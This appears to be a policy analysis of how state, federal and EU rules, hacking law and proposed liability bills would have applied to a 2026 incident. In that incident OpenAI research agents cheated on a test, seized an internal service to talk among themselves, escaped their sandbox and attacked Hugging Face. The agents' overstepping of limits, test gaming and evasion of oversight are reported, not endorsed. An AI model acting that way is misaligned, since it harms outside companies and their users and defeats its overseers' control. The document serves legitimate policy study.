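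Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028. OpenAI's trouble lasted about ten weeks, from the first known note on the agents' message board on May 12 to July 20, so an annual audit could easily have come too early or too late to catch it. An auditor might still have noticed that OpenAI was running dangerous tests without the monitors it used elsewhere.

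### The FRONTIER Act

Of these measures, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) fits the breach best. The bill, from Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.), is dated July 22, a day after OpenAI admitted its part, so the sponsors had probably written most of it beforehand. It grew out of one part of a longer draft they released in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

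The bill uses much of SB 53's language but removes the condition that a loss of control must cause death or injury, so the breach would almost certainly have counted as a critical safety incident. A developer would have to report such an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened.

OpenAI announced its role on July 21, a day after recognizing it, and so would have met any of these deadlines for the attack on Hugging Face. But on June 27, its staff had already learned that agents had taken control of an internal service and were using it to communicate. If that counted as a loss of control, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on June 30, eight days before the agents returned to the internet, and a 15-day deadline like California's would have expired on July 12, during the attack. The bill doesn't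 define "loss of control", however, and staff who saw no need to stop the test might not have thought a report was required.

The FRONTIER Act also provides for much stronger outside scrutiny than SB 53:

- Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their safety plans.
- The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier.
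- The verifier would have access to unredacted records and staff, and would report to the government at least every six months.
- The under secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident.

OpenAI would almost certainly fall into the top group. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate, a question METR and Redwood had to leave out of their August inquiry.

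The bill would also grant emergency powers close to those Public Citizen wanted. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals possible. Defying an order could cost $10 million per day, and a person who did so willfully could face ten years in prison.

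The secretary would have struggled to justify such an order in late June. The bill sets the same threshold for a catastrophe as SB 53, and the evidence known then was that agents had cheated on a test and taken over a service inside OpenAI's network. The case would have been stronger on July 20, when OpenAI knew that the agents had attacked another company, but by then OpenAI was already stopping the test.

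Timing would have been a problem too. Even if Congress had passed the bill on January 1, 2026, the Commerce Department could have taken until June 30 to set up the reporting system. OpenAI's first safety plan and audit would not have been due until 2027.

By early September the bill, H.R. 9925, was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. FedScoop reported in August that Trahan had urged Congress to hold hearings and advance the bill, writing that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system".

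### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, protect their models, and report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. The EU's code of practice for such models, which OpenAI signed in 2025, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

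The duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Next Web. The penalties are much larger than California's. A company with $10 billion in worldwide turnover could owe up to $300 million.

OpenAI may have a good defense. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The exemption applies to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never planned to sell the internal research model that drove most of the attack.

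The exemption is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The Commission could also argue that an exemption for research was not meant to cover break-ins at other companies. The Act does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned for its agents to operate outside one.

It is also unclear whether the breach was a "serious incident". The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The theft of users' private data might qualify under the last of these.

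The Commission may soon have to take a position. By mid-October, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

### Hacking laws

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, has no exception for unreleased models and lets some victims sue for damages. But *AI Gone Rogue*, an analysis from the law firm Ballard Spahr, says that most crimes under the act require intent and that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

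The three lawyers think a case against a company like OpenAI is plausible under a part of the law covering reckless damage. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI took a known risk when it told a very capable model to exploit software flaws, removed some safeguards and left it a limited outside connection. The lawyers cite a 1991 case in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

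This provision would be hard to apply to OpenAI because recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must be intentional. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and in another case that Cohen and colleagues cite, the carmaker Porsche deliberately sent the software update that caused the harm. OpenAI, however, had tried to keep its agents off the internet. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the agents' intentions count as the company's, or that OpenAI knew enough by July 7 that its decision to resume testing amounted to intent.

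Trump's June order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, so a prosecution is possible. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they reduced safeguards and who approved it, because a documented risk analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. Those records would also be useful to a congressional committee.

#### The lawsuit against OpenAI

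Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29 in San Francisco Superior Court. It seeks no damages, only an order forbidding OpenAI from entering other people's computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's assessment that this appears to be the first public case that tries to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) also treats the suit as a milestone.

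LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking law, which forbids a person to "knowingly and without permission" access a computer or cause someone else to. LASST relies on another state law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, to counter the defense that the agents acted alone. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the provision, which bars a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

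AB 316 removes one defense, but the rest of the case would still have to be proved. OpenAI can still argue that it did not *knowingly* cause the access, because it recognized its agents' role only after the attack had ended. LASST's best reply is probably that OpenAI already knew in May and June that its agents were getting around their restrictions.

LASST also has to show that the breach harmed it. California's hacking law lets the owner of an affected computer sue, but LASST doesn't own Hugging Face's servers, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law requires plaintiffs to have been injured themselves, and LASST said its staff had "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators and the public about the breach. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling gives this argument some support. The court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's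 staff had spent time responding to one of Aetna's policies.

OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit". No ruling was known by early December. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, LASST could ask for the messages behind the June 27 advice. Congress had not obtained those messages.

On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a much broader order that would stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, according to Bot Mutiny. The request is part of a lawsuit that Florida filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, before the breach.

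### Hawley's liability proposal

Senator Hawley wants to settle some of the questions these cases raise by statute. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents commit hacking, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

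OpenAI both built and used the agents in the breach, so either rule could apply to it. A plaintiff could allege reckless design, citing OpenAI's finding that the research model had earned rewards in training for getting around restrictions, or reckless deployment, citing the decisions to continue testing on June 27 and July 7. Both claims would depend on how much the people involved understood.

Hawley summarized the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", which describes strict liability, where a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. His proposal is less strict because it requires recklessness, so OpenAI might not have to pay for harm it caused.

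Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability at Hawley's September hearing, but only for the gravest harms. Liu reports that these were injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure, so his proposal would probably not have covered the breach.

Ohm also suggested giving people a right to sue under the CFAA when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. Some victims can already sue under the CFAA, so the main benefit would be clarifying that developers are responsible for their agents.

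Existing law could cover some of this. Ohm pointed to state laws on negligence and defective products and to federal and state bans on unfair or deceptive business practices. But he told Liu that without new legislation there would be "a lot of confusing case law". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

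An important advantage of liability over detailed safety rules is that lawmakers don't have to know which safeguards work. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to find out for itself. Liability would also address the open letter's complaint that outsiders bear the risks of companies' tests.

But liability works poorly after a near miss. The known damage to Hugging Face was modest, so a damages award might be small compared with the danger the breach revealed. Liability also depends on someone suing. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action, which he attributed to unspecified "structural reasons". Hugging Face may prefer to stay on good terms with OpenAI, with which it cooperated in the investigation.

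### A shutdown switch, a pause and a better-funded testing center

Reps. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) cited the breach when they introduced a bill to require "kill switches" that can rapidly shut down AI models. According to FedScoop, Lieu's announcement also mentioned the Trump administration's use of export controls to restrain Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns.

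A kill switch would have done little to stop the July attack, because OpenAI could already shut down its agents but had not noticed the attack. A switch would be more useful against a model that had copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, which did not happen here.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Casar announced a much broader bill in September. It would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, ABC News reports. If a pause had covered the research model, OpenAI could not have trained it or run the test it escaped from. But a pause would also stop useful and harmless research, and the bill's effect would depend heavily on what counts as advanced.

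Obernolte's call for more resources for CAISI would change much less. The longer bill that he and Trahan drafted in June would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). More staff would help CAISI measure how well a model can hack, but would not give it the power to inspect a company's sandbox or stop a test.

None of these federal bills is known to have passed either chamber by early December 2026, and Hawley's and Sanders's had been announced only in outline that fall. Any that have not become law when this Congress ends in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

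### The fight over state laws

The open letter's request to preserve the states' authority conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new duties on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits or disclosure of catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets.

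The dispute began with the June draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and that Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism over preemption.

Two weeks later, the more than 130 groups organized by Demand Progress argued in their letter that Congress would "freeze" the states' work over "a patchwork that has not materialized", according to Radio Free's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. The groups wrote that states had deliberately kept their laws consistent. Demand Progress called the bill a federal ban on state regulation of AI, which is an exaggeration because the bill covers only AI development.

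The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause in July but also made it last longer, with no end date. The FRONTIER Act would let states enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. California's hacking law would still apply because it doesn't single out AI developers. AB 316 probably would too, since it doesn't cover disclosure, audits or reporting. LASST's lawsuit could therefore continue even if the bill passed.

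The argument for a single national standard is that developers offer the same models across the country and should not have to satisfy fifty sets of rules. Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill's "clear, uniform" standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. California accepted a version of this argument when it passed SB 53, which bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

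So far the evidence favors the groups' claim that there is no patchwork of state laws. California and New York have different reporting deadlines, but a company that meets New York's can also meet California's. Conflicts could still develop as states add rules. After the breach, California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill on independent verification organizations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. Companies could have to pay for the same work twice if the state and federal governments each had their own system of verifiers.

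The FRONTIER Act's shorter deadline and broader definition of an incident would have improved on California's incident-reporting rule. State attorneys general could also request the federal reports and sue developers for violations. But if Commerce Department officials wrote weak standards or neglected to enforce them, states could not fill the gap with their own rules. The bill also has no whistleblower protections.

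Congress has a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reporting. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept reports filed under a federal system instead of state reports if the federal rules are at least as strict. Companies could then file one report, and states could still adopt stronger protections, as the open letter asks.

### What none of them would have caught

Of these measures, only a pause on development would have dealt with the unknown flaws that let the agents out. A verifier could have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed, but neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act specifically requires a second barrier or constant monitoring of tests. Federal officials could add these requirements when they write the FRONTIER Act's minimum standards.

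Another weakness of the safety plans is that they cover only catastrophes. A company could follow its plan and still accept a substantial risk that its agents will break into another business, as long as it doesn't expect 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Most incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 were far below that threshold.

Reporting rules also depend on what a company notices. A deadline for reporting the attack on Hugging Face could not have started until OpenAI recognized its agents' role. The earlier warnings might have started one, but different teams had seen them. A legal duty to report would give a company a reason to connect such warnings, but wouldn't guarantee that it did.

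Even a prompt report might not have reached Hugging Face, because under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, developers report to government offices, which keep the reports confidential. Neither measure requires developers to warn a company when their agents attack it.
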